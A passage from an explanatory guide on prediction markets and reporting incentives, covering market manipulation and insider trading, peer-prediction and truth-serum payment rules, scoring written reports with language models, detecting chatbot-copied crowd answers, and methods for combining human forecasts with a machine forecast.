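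Paying the monitor per report raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per market, with increases in 34 of 40 simulated markets. The payment rule also changed who profited. In a smaller version of the simulation where Claude models read the news, people represented by the stronger model earned 12.5 more units of profit than those represented by the weaker one when the sponsor paid the monitor for new evidence. The gap was 2.9 units, within the margin of error, when the sponsor paid per report.

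The best improvement for a sponsor to fund depended on what the market already had. Making trading perfectly easy added 0.37 to the market's overall score if the sponsor did it first, and nothing if everything else was already ideal. Better evidence added only 0.09 when it came first, because evidence is of little use if nobody can afford to trade on it, but 0.33 when it came last.

Chen and colleagues also tried batch clearing, which collects orders for a while and then fills them all at one price, so that speed brings no advantage. With it, slow traders gained 9.2 on average instead of losing 3.4. But it didn't protect them in the version with Claude models, so an organiser who wants to shield people from fast bots should test the rule before relying on it. No real people took part in any of these tests, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a market beats averaging everyone's forecasts.

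### Thin trading and manipulation

Most prediction markets attract few traders unless the question is famous. On an exchange, the signs of thin trading are long waits between trades, a wide gap between buying and selling prices, and single small orders that move the price a lot. A market scoring rule hides thin trading because it always offers a price. The foundry's price may sit at 5% because everyone agrees or because nobody has looked, so the organiser should record how many people viewed the question and chose not to trade.

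A small subsidy makes the price cheap to distort. A prankster who moves the foundry's price from 5% to 60% risks losing $86.50 when b is $100, but only $4.32 when b is $5.

Some people have a stronger motive. Suppose the price has correctly reached 60%, and a manager who plays golf with the foundry's owner wants to protect the foundry's orders. Pushing the price back to 5% costs that manager an expected $114 when b is $100, a small sum if a large order depends on it. Whoever corrects the price can expect to earn the same $114, so manipulation can attract better-informed traders, but only if somebody else knows the truth and is paying attention.

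Galanis cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days. In Galanis's own markets, the starting price made no difference on average but mattered in the hardest version. The main warning sign is a large move that no news or stated reason explains, especially by someone who keeps trading at a loss. The organiser of an internal market can require traders to give a reason for any large move and can avoid basing a decision on the price at a single moment.

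### Contracts that tempt people to cause the event

The foundry question counts as a miss unless the goods-in log shows the full order by 5 p.m. on Friday. A warehouse clerk who has bet on a miss could unload the castings on time but wait until Monday to log them. With b at $100, a clerk who had raised the price of a miss from 5% to 95% would earn $294 by logging the order late.

The law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) notes that contracts are especially open to manipulation when one or a few people control the event. The CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates these markets in the US. Chen and colleagues would keep contracts off the market if they create an incentive to cause the event.

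The warning sign in the data is a bet by someone who could affect the outcome or the record of it, particularly when the result depends on a last-minute action. A factory can still use the knowledge of a clerk in that position by paying the clerk a fixed fee to report facts and having someone with no stake in the market check the log.

### Insiders

Public exchanges have had a run of cases in which traders seem to have known the answer:

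- US prosecutors have charged a soldier who allegedly bet $33,000 that the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would be captured and ended up with more than $400,000, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.
- A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients, as described by Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*.
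- Kalshi flagged trades on President Trump's speeches that appear to have made about $90,000 for a teleprompter operator employed by the government, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*.
- In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly picked an unlikely candidate as the next White House press secretary, as reported in Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

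A charge isn't a conviction, and a lucky long shot can look like inside knowledge.

The case for tolerating insiders is that they have the information a prediction market exists to collect. Bossaerts and colleagues, cited by Galanis, studied markets that used the logarithmic scoring rule. They found that informed traders were a small minority who could be recognised from their trading alone, and that markets that included them forecast better.

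Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that trading on non-public information isn't in itself unlawful under US commodities law. It generally becomes unlawful when the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Exchanges' own rules can be stricter.

But the duties exist for good reasons. An auditor's clients would stop sharing their accounts if the auditor's staff bet on them, and a jump in the price before a military raid could warn its target. Insiders can also drive other traders away. On an exchange without a sponsor, an insider's profit comes from the other traders, and people who expect to trade against a teleprompter operator will sensibly stop. The market then gets thinner, and the next insider has less to gain by revealing anything.

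Insiders may also supply less information than their profits suggest. If the allegation against the soldier is true, he paid on average at most about 8 cents for each dollar his shares returned. Someone with such strong information had good reason to buy quietly and keep the price low. The small bets on the press secretary would also have barely moved the price.

The value of the information matters too. Chen and colleagues cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that trading early on news that will come out anyway can be very profitable but do society little good. For example, everyone will hear the words of a speech within hours. Early news that a foundry can't pay for fuel is more useful, because a factory that buys from the foundry can still find another supplier.

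Regulators have responded by enforcing existing law and adding new rules. In February 2026, the CFTC issued an advisory about two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi, according to Dechert. The CFTC's enforcement director confirmed in the spring that insider trading law covers these contracts (Chepkova, 2026, *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*). A rule the commission approved in November requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, under a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to connect a suspicious bet with someone's job. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading already helps to expose insiders, though he has an obvious interest in saying so (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch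 insider trading*).

CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a further rule, which the CFTC approved on 4 December. The commission will decide whether each contract involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful acts is against the public interest. It will weigh benefits such as price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information, and a review can take up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

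A company running its own market is in an easier position. The plant manager learned about the unanswered phone calls while working for the factory, so the factory can permit the manager to use that information. The factory also pays the rewards, so the manager doesn't profit at a colleague's expense. But the foundry's driver owes duties to the foundry, and paying the driver to reveal its finances could breach them. The organiser should state in writing which information people may use, exclude anything they hold in confidence for someone else, and forbid them from using the market's prices to trade elsewhere.

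## Paying for reports when no outcome will settle the question

Every payment described so far, in a contest or a market, depends on the question resolving. But some of the factory's questions will resolve too late to pay anybody, or never. The castings it sells to bridge builders, for example, should last sixty years. And if the purchasing department moves its orders to another foundry because of the manager's warning, nobody will ever know whether the first foundry would have survived had it kept them.

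The simplest payment is a flat fee, which may be enough for someone who only has to repeat what they already know. But it gives people no reason to look closely or to report bad news about a friend's foundry. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules, is meant to give them a reason by scoring each report against other people's reports.

### Scoring one inspector against another

Suppose two inspectors examine a batch of bridge castings, and each reports "high" or "low" quality. The batch is equally likely to be good or bad. Each inspector sees signs of high quality with probability 0.8 if the batch is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the two reports are independent given the batch's actual quality.

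The factory could pay the inspectors whenever they agree, but that can reward lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which 85% of customers have a good experience with a good product and 45% with a bad one. A customer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next customer will report a good one. If payment depends only on agreement, the unhappy customer does best by reporting a good experience.

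Their solution is to turn each report into a forecast of the other person's report, and to score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. For the inspectors, it works like this:

1. If an inspector reports "high", the organiser calculates that the batch is good with probability 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55 = 0.727.
2. The colleague will then report "high" with probability 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.
3. If the inspector reports "low", the same calculation gives 0.222 for a good batch and 0.411 for a "high" from the colleague.
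4. The inspector receives the log score of whichever forecast applies, once the colleague's report is in.

An inspector who saw "high" and reports it expects 0.664 × ln 0.664 + 0.336 × ln 0.336 = −0.639. The other cases follow in the same way, assuming that the colleague is honest:

| What the inspector saw | Expected score for reporting "high" | Expected score for reporting "low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
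| High | −0.639 | −0.768 |
| Low | −0.810 | −0.677 |

Honesty pays better in both rows. The scores are all negative, but adding a constant doesn't affect the incentives. If the factory multiplies the scores by $100 and adds $109, an inspector earns between $0 and $68 per batch, and expects to earn at least $13 less by lying. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to training and evaluating language models.

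The payments also have to cover the work of inspecting. Someone who skips the inspection and writes "high" expects a score of −0.716, while someone who inspects and reports honestly expects −0.656. If an inspection costs $30 in time, the factory needs to multiply the scores by about $500 to make inspecting worthwhile. If the factory could score the same reports against the batch's true quality, about $120 would be enough. Scoring against a colleague's opinion requires a larger multiplier because that opinion is a noisy substitute for the truth.

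### The trouble with rewarding agreement

Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But it isn't the only one. If both inspectors always write "high", each earns ln 0.664 = −0.410, which is better than the −0.656 they average by being honest, and neither has to inspect anything.

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Alice Gao and colleagues had online participants play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments, and the players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. When the payments didn't depend on other players' reports, most players consistently told the truth. So peer prediction can be worse than a flat fee when people have nothing to lose by being honest.

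Peer prediction may also punish someone for being the only person to know something, and this second problem matters more to an organiser looking for private information. Suppose one inspector has learned that the foundry is melting down poor scrap, and knows that the colleague has seen only polished samples and will write "high" nine times out of ten. A false "high" now has a better expected score (−0.478) than an honest "low" (−0.853), because the payments were calculated for two inspectors with the same kind of evidence. Peer prediction can still reward knowledge that leaves traces several people can see, such as rough edges on the castings.

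The organiser also needs to know the probabilities (here 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3), and the inspectors have to accept them. Most later methods try to remove this requirement, the reward for lazy agreement, or both.

### Asking people what others will answer

The psychologist Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

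- answer part: ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share), using a geometric average
- prediction part: a penalty for the distance between your predicted shares and the actual ones.

The answer part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. It relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it. With a large group of inspectors, those who saw "high" predict that 66% will report "high", and those who saw "low" predict 41%. If the batch is good, 80% report "high" but the average prediction is 60%, so "high" scores ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.28 and "low" scores −0.63. If the batch is bad, "low" scores 0.34 and "high" scores −0.46. An inspector who saw "high" therefore expects a score of 0.08 for reporting "high" and −0.37 for reporting "low".

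The organiser no longer needs to know any probabilities, though the inspectors must have the same starting beliefs. If everyone writes "high" and predicts that everyone will, the answer part of the score is ln(1/1) = 0, while honesty averages 0.10. The organiser has to give the prediction part less weight than the answer part, because at equal weights the two cancel out across the group and honesty also averages zero. A rare answer can still score well if people expected it to be rarer. But the proof requires a large group, and few participants could check for themselves that honesty pays.

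*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method on people. Participants said which items they recognised on a list of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. Unlike the players in *Trick or Treat*, these participants answered a long list of questions about themselves, which probably gave them less opportunity to learn a joint strategy.

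Prelec and two colleagues later used the same predictions to choose an answer. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because big, famous cities often are capitals. If 60% answer yes but people predict on average that 75% will, "no" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the method chooses this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg can foresee the common mistake, while those who make it expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The method fails if the people who are right don't realise that others will be wrong.

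Question 6 on the foundry sheet already collects the predictions for both methods. But with only five or six respondents, one answer moves the actual share by about 20 percentage points, so the factory shouldn't base payments on it.

### Comparing answers across many questions

If the inspectors examine many similar batches, the organiser can find out how often they would agree by chance. The correlated agreement rule pays an inspector 1 if their answer on a batch matches a colleague's answer on the same batch, and takes away 1 if it matches the colleague's answer on a different batch.

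Two honest inspectors agree on 63% of batches. Their answers about two different batches match 50.5% of the time, and deducting this rate leaves each inspector an average of 0.125. If both always write "high", their answers also match across different batches every time, so they earn nothing. The deduction matters most when one answer is much more common. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) give the example of workers checking messages for toxicity when only 5% are toxic. Without the deduction, workers could earn more by marking every message "not toxic" than by reading them.

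When there are more than two possible answers, a pair of answers counts as agreement if it turns up on the same question more often than chance would predict. For example, "poor" and "very poor" might count as agreeing. The organiser can estimate these frequencies from the reports, so nobody has to state a probability or predict anyone's answer.

The rule assumes that the questions are alike and that people can't see some other feature to coordinate on. Suppose both inspectors write "high" whenever the batch has an even serial number. They always agree on the same batch and agree half the time on different batches, so each earns 0.5. That is four times the reward for honest inspection, yet the reports contain no information about the castings. In an online survey, people can coordinate on a chatbot's answer in the same way.

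### Correcting for a colleague's mistakes

All these rules reward a person for giving reports that are related to other people's reports, which isn't quite the same as rewarding accuracy. Surrogate scoring rules aim to recover the Brier or log score the person would have received if the outcome were known. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) treats another person's report as a faulty measurement of the outcome and corrects for its errors.

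Write S₁ for the score a forecast would get if the batch were good, and S₀ for its score if the batch were bad. Let e₁ be the probability that the colleague reports "low" on a good batch, and e₀ the probability of "high" on a bad one. The forecaster's score is

- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the colleague reports "high"
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the colleague reports "low".

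For our inspectors, e₁ is 0.2 and e₀ is 0.3. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the batch is good would have a Brier score of 0.09 if it is good and 0.49 if it is bad. The formulas give −0.07 when the colleague reports "high" and 0.73 when the colleague reports "low". Neither is a sensible score for a single forecast, but on average they equal the Brier score. The expected score is 0.8 × (−0.07) + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.09 if the batch is good and 0.3 × (−0.07) + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.49 if it is bad.

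The organiser can estimate the error rates without ever learning the truth. Suppose 60% of batches are good and three inspectors report on each. One inspector reports "high" on 60% of batches, two given inspectors both do on 42%, and all three do on 31.8%. Only two sets of numbers fit those three frequencies: the true one, and its mirror image with "good" and "bad" swapped. To choose between them, the organiser needs just one fact, which is whether more than half of the batches are good. (The method doesn't work if exactly half are.)

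With enough people and questions, honesty is then each person's best choice whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information. This guarantee is much stronger than the original method's, but it depends on conditional independence. If the inspectors all base their reports on serial numbers, their reports match perfectly, and the calculation treats them as if they never make mistakes.

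Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 sets of real human forecasts and judgments whose outcomes were known. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting programme, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from studies at MIT. They calculated each person's surrogate score without using the outcomes, then compared it with the person's true score. For the Brier and log scores, the correlation was above 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets. The best rival method reached that level in at most 6 sets. Correlated agreement, which wasn't designed for this purpose, reached it in none. Surrogate scores were close to true scores for good forecasters but too favourable for poor ones.

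The crowds were large and usually right. The geopolitical sets averaged between 33 and 1,301 answers per question, and the majority was correct 86% to 96% of the time. The MIT sets had fewer people, and their majorities were right 58% to 76% of the time. Nobody was paid by the rule, so the test shows that it can identify good forecasters, but not that it makes people honest. A factory with three inspectors and forty batches would get very noisy scores, because dividing by 1 − e₁ − e₀ magnifies every chance disagreement. If each inspector were right only 60% of the time, the divisor would be 0.2.

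### Predicting the forecasters

Long-range questions are often one of a kind, which rules out methods that need many similar questions. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and co-workers proposed in 2021, pays people according to how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Each group has a reason to think hard if it expects the other to do so. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, people paid this way forecast about as accurately as people paid by a proper scoring rule.

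The method assumes that the truth is the best guess at what the other group will say, which is plausible when everyone works from the same public evidence. But like scoring people against the best other forecasters, it gives the plant manager a reason to report the others' 5% instead of 60%. The manager could first share the driver's story with the other group, but then the organiser already has the information and needs the payment only to get people to weigh it carefully.

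In a self-resolving market, people report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market closes at a random moment. The organiser then pays everyone by a market scoring rule, treating the last price as the probability of the outcome. A version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen developed in 2023 assumes that the last person has seen every earlier report and knows something more, so the final price is the best available estimate of the truth.

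Suppose an inspector who saw "high" moves the probability of a good batch from 50% to 72.7%, and the payment scale b is $100. If the market closes at 90%, the inspector receives 0.9 × 37.47 − 0.1 × 60.61 = $27.66. If it closes at 30%, the inspector pays $31.19. If later traders are honest and well informed, the inspector expects the final price to average 72.7% and expects to earn $10.72, the same as if the true quality were later revealed.

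But if nobody trades afterwards, the inspector's own report is the final price. The inspector could then earn $63.71 by moving it to 99%, whatever the castings are like. This is why the closing time has to be random and the last few traders should get a flat fee. Even if others trade later, an exaggerated report can pull the final price towards it.

Della Penna (2026) studies the general problem in *Beyond Self-Resolution* and argues that a report should influence the organiser's decision but not the answer used to score it. If payments depend only on a record produced from everyone's reports, the advantage of honesty shrinks exponentially as more people supply the same information, because one report hardly changes the record. Scoring each person against a record made without their report keeps the advantage constant.

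Della Penna also calculates how much influence is tolerable. If a person can shift the probability of the reference answer by at most ε, and the reference answer can change their payment by at most L, honesty loses at most 2Lε of its advantage. In the inspectors' original scheme, the advantage is about $13 and L is $68, so honesty is still sure to pay if ε is below about 9.5 percentage points. Raising the stakes increases both amounts in proportion, so it leaves this limit unchanged, but it does help against an outside motive, such as the golf-playing manager's wish to protect the foundry's orders. To reduce ε, the organiser can replace the reference answer with an independent check on a random share of questions.

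### Paying for written reports

The rules so far apply to reports given as ticks or percentages. An inspector's tacit knowledge may come out more easily in a paragraph about how the castings look and sound. The rules are hard to apply to such paragraphs, though, because nobody can write down in advance how likely a colleague is to produce each possible one.

A language model can estimate this because it assigns a probability to every next word in a text. Lu and colleagues use it to score one review by how well it predicts another. They first have a model rewrite both reviews in a standard format, so that similar writing styles don't raise the score. Then they put one review in the prompt and add up the log probabilities the model gives to the words of the other. This total replaces the log score in the inspectors' scheme. For models that don't reveal word probabilities, a cruder version splits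 the second review into separate judgments and has the model rate, from −3 to 3, how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each one.

Two reviews can resemble each other because both summarise the same product. A second version of the method therefore also puts a synopsis in the prompt. For the foundry, the synopsis might be the delivery records and the AI system's own report. Suppose an inspector notes pinholes in the castings and a colleague writes that the moulding sand was damp. The model gives the colleague's remark a 2% probability from the synopsis alone and 10% when the prompt also includes the inspector's note, so the note scores ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 above the baseline. A note that deliveries have slowed scores nothing extra, because the records already showed it. The payment therefore depends on what people add to the information the machine already has.

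Lu and colleagues tried both versions on a sample of 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, before chatbots could have written the reviews. In 500 trials, they scored a human review by how well it predicted another human's review of the same paper, then replaced it with one written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and scored that.

| Replacement review | Synopsis in the prompt | Average drop in score | Standard deviation of the drop |
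| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper's abstract | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | None | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4 | Paper's abstract | 5.4 | 14.7 |

All four drops are statistically significant. Adding the abstract made the GPT-4 reviews much easier to tell apart from human ones, but only on average. The drops roughly follow a bell curve, so the human review would score higher than GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. An organiser would need to average many reviews per person before using the scores for anything important.

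Lu and colleagues also tested the scores on cruder failings. When they replaced a review with one of a different paper, the text-based scores detected the swap far more clearly than a comparison of numerical ratings did. On Yelp restaurant reviews, which are shorter, the scores barely changed when every other sentence was deleted.

The experiment assumes that a human expert's review is better than a model's, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Lu and colleagues accept that their method would be largely unnecessary if human reviews stopped being better. They also didn't test people who try to game the method. Someone could fill a note with complaints that colleagues are likely to make, or add text meant to manipulate the scoring model. Della Penna proposes converting each report into a fixed list of claims and sources before scoring it.

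A person who reports a fact that no one else noticed still earns nothing for it if no colleague mentions anything connected with it. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) avoids relying on colleagues by scoring text against a reference text known to be good. The factory could have its chief inspector write up a few batches in detail and score the other inspectors' notes against those. This works only where an expert can give the batches full attention, and anything the expert misses will also be missing from the reference.

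### When people hand in a chatbot's answer

Participants who paste the question into a chatbot get similar answers, and a rule that rewards agreement will pay them for it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which as many as 40% of workers on a crowdsourcing site used language models for a summarising task. This harms a survey meant to add to a machine forecast more than ordinary laziness does, because the organiser pays for machine output a second time and the agreement makes that output look like independent human support.

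Software that detects AI writing can't check answers given by ticking a box. Zhang and colleagues instead adapt correlated agreement. The organiser asks a language model the same questions, groups the questions by the model's answer, and compares people's answers only within each group. An inspector gains 1 if her answer on a batch matches a colleague's, and loses 1 if it matches the colleague's answer on a different batch that the model answered the same way.

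Suppose the chatbot judges castings exactly as well as an inspector does, and makes its mistakes independently. The average payments are:

| Who does what | Ordinary correlated agreement | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both inspect honestly | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.495 | 0 |
| One inspects, one copies | 0.125 | 0 |

Without the correction, copying pays four times as much as inspecting. With it, copiers earn nothing, because their reports always match, both within a group and on different batches. Honest inspectors lose about a quarter of their pay, because part of what they know is also in the chatbot's answer.

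A chatbot gives different answers on different runs, so the organiser's copy of an answer won't be identical to a participant's. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. They collected labels from five language models. Holding one run of a model fixed reduced the correlation between other runs but didn't remove it, so the assumptions behind the method's strongest guarantee failed.

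A weaker condition generally held, provided the organiser used the same model as the cheaters. After controlling for that model's answer, two people agreed with each other more than a model agreed with a person or with another run of itself. Under this condition, the method deters people who copy or guess on some or all of the questions, but it may not deter someone who does the work and then blends their own answer with the chatbot's.

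Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The figures below show the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | With the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
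| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction made a large difference only in the last task. In the worst tenth of that task's simulated crowds, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheaters above honest workers. With the correction, the corresponding figure was 0.77. Older statistical methods did better when there were few chatbot users or when each used a different model, because the chatbot users' answers then stood out from the crowd's.

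Having the model's answers to half the questions was usually enough to beat the uncorrected rule, and a fifth was sometimes enough. If the organiser doesn't know which chatbot people are using, they can compute each person's score with several and keep the lowest. Some real workers still scored below the average cheater, so a low score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating.

All of this assumes that human judgment is the standard. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, any agreement that remains among people after controlling for the model's answer may have little to do with the truth. On forecasting questions, where the best machines now match the best people, two managers might share a view that differs from the model's because both heard the driver's story, or because both believe the same myth about small foundries. The score can't distinguish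 these cases, and although the pilot's incremental-information regression can, it needs outcomes.

### Checking a few answers properly

The organiser can often pay to find out the truth for some questions. After the inspectors have reported, the factory could cut open one batch in ten, chosen at random, pay for the reports on those batches according to how well they match what is inside, and pay a flat fee for the rest. An inspector then can't earn more by agreeing with a colleague or a chatbot that is wrong.

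In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compare spot checks alone with spot checks combined with peer prediction. They show that whenever people can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to get, peer prediction has an equilibrium in which nobody does the work. For a large set of peer-prediction methods, spot checks alone gave stronger guarantees with fewer checks.

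Checking only some reports requires higher stakes on each one checked. In the inspectors' example, a $30 inspection required a payment scale of about $120 if the factory checked every batch, so it requires about $1,200 if the factory checks one batch in ten. Peer prediction required $500. With these numbers, spot checks need larger stakes than peer prediction unless the factory can check at least about a quarter of the batches, but they don't rely on the other inspector being honest.

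No spot check can show whether the foundry would have survived if the factory had kept ordering from it. But the factory can still pay the manager a fee for reporting the driver's request for cash, then check the report by asking the driver.

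## Combining human reports with the machine forecast

However the factory pays people, it must combine several human reports and a machine forecast into one number to act on. Simply averaging them tends to dilute the private information the factory paid for.

### Counting shared evidence once

The problem is easiest to see in log-odds, because conditionally independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Suppose public records move a machine from even odds to a 70% chance that a supplier will miss a shipment, which is a log-odds of 0.85. Three buyers have read the same records, and each has also noticed a separate clue that adds 0.4. Each buyer therefore has a log-odds of 1.25 and reports 78%.

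| Way of combining the forecasts | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the three buyers | 1.25 | 78% |
| Average the buyers and the machine | 1.15 | 76% |
| Add all four forecasts as if they were independent | 4.6 | 99% |
| Count the records once and each clue once | 2.05 | 89% |

No buyer knows what the other two have noticed, so no average of their reports can exceed 78%. Adding the four forecasts counts the records four times. The right answer starts from the machine and adds each buyer's departure from it:

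log-odds(final) = log-odds(machine) + sum of [log-odds(person) − log-odds(machine)]

This assumes that every buyer has fully accounted for the machine's evidence and has a separate clue. If all three had heard the same story from the same driver, the combined forecast would be 78%, and if two of them had, it would be 84%. The buyers would each report 78% in all these cases, so the organiser needs the facts they list on the question sheet to tell the cases apart. The organiser should adjust the forecast only once for each fact, however many people report it. Different facts can also overlap. A request for cash and an unpaid invoice might both come from the same shortage of money, and would then count for little more than one clue.

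Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give an example in which the same correction works for quantities. In that example, the truth is the sum of the k forecasters' estimates minus k − 1 times the estimate they all started from. They also prove that someone who doesn't know the starting estimate can't guarantee results much better than averaging. A contest organiser can use the machine's forecast in place of the starting estimate.

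### A fixed weight

The method that needs the least data is to choose a weight w in advance:

log-odds(final) = (1 − w) × log-odds(machine) + w × log-odds(people)

A weighted blend assumes that the right answer lies between the two forecasts. In the example, the right answer is 89%, which lies outside them, so no weight between 0 and 1 can produce it. But blending rarely goes badly wrong. The blend's log score is never worse than the average of the two forecasts' log scores, taken with the same weights.

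Whether the factory averages probabilities or log-odds matters most when some forecasts are extreme. With equal weights on the machine's 5% and the plant manager's 60%, averaging probabilities gives 32.5%, while averaging log-odds gives 22%. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to more certain forecasts. If three people report 50% and a fourth reports 0.01%, it gives 9%, so the organiser should limit reports to between, say, 1% and 99%.

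### Pushing the average outwards

Extremising means moving an average forecast away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

final = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

which multiplies the log-odds by a. A factor of 2.43 turns 70% into 89%.

Their first reason is that careless errors drag the mean towards 50%. Someone who believes 99% might say 70% by mistake but can't say 128%. Errors don't affect the median in this way. Their second reason is that people who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. If ten people each say 60% because of different evidence, the evidence together justifies more than 60%.

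Baron and colleagues looked for the best factor on about 80 two-option questions from a large study of international events.

| Forecasters | Average used | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More expert, by their own rating | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, by their own rating | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
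| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons, since experts hold back less and the median needs less correction. But each factor was chosen using the same questions it was scored on, so these gains are probably overstated. In other cases the best factor was below 1, presumably because people were overconfident.

The right factor depends on how much people's information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that an average forecast needs little extremising if it comes from close collaborators and a lot if it comes from very different sources. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need almost none. In the example with three buyers, the factor should be 1.64 if their clues are separate and 1 if they share one clue. A forum post, *Principled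 extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, objects that the factor is an extra number for the organiser to choose.

Extremising can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the machine gives the foundry a 5% chance of missing its shipment, and three buyers with separate clues each say 10%. Extremising their 10% by a factor of 1.73 moves it further from 50%, to 2%, even though every buyer thinks the machine's forecast is too low. Adding the three clues to the machine's forecast gives 33%.

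Neyman and Roughgarden avoid this by multiplying the average's distance from the shared starting estimate by a factor that depends on the number of forecasters and approaches √3, about 1.73, in large groups. With five forecasters, plain averaging is guaranteed to capture at least 34% of the improvement that someone with everybody's information could make, and moving the average outwards raises this minimum to 41%. The guarantee requires each extra clue to be worth less than the one before, so it fails for questions like the one about the pump's housing and cover, where neither fact helps without the other.

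### Using people's guesses about each other

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduced pivoting, which asks people for their own forecast and for a guess at the others' average forecast. The gap between the average forecast and the average guess shows whether people's private information favors a higher or lower forecast.

Suppose the records suggest that a shipment will be two days late, but it will be ten days late. Many buyers have read the records, and each also has a noisy clue. The clues average ten days. Each buyer weights the records and their own clue equally, so the buyers' forecasts average six days. Each buyer's best guess of the others' clues is their own forecast, so they expect the others' forecasts to average halfway between their own forecast and the records. These guesses about the others' forecasts average four days.

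Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" adds the gap of two days to the average forecast once, which gives eight. The neutral pivot, introduced earlier, adds it twice and gives ten. The exact formula for a large crowd is

final = average forecast + (average forecast − average guess) / (p × w),

where p is the share of people who have a private clue and w is the weight they give it. Here p is 1 and w is 0.5, so adding the gap twice is exactly right. If only half the buyers had a clue, the averages would be 4 and 2.5, and the neutral pivot would give seven.

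The organiser knows neither p nor w. *Neutral Pivoting* proves that, in a large crowd, two is the largest multiplier that never has a higher expected squared error than simple averaging, whatever p and w are. The proof assumes that people's clues are separate and equally good. In tests on twelve datasets, with crowds of 46 to 165 people, the neutral pivot beat the simple average on all twelve and every other method on eight. It lowered the error by 9% for guesses of the calories in food, but by less than 1% for first-round college basketball games. In hindsight, a multiplier above two would have been best for nine of the datasets.

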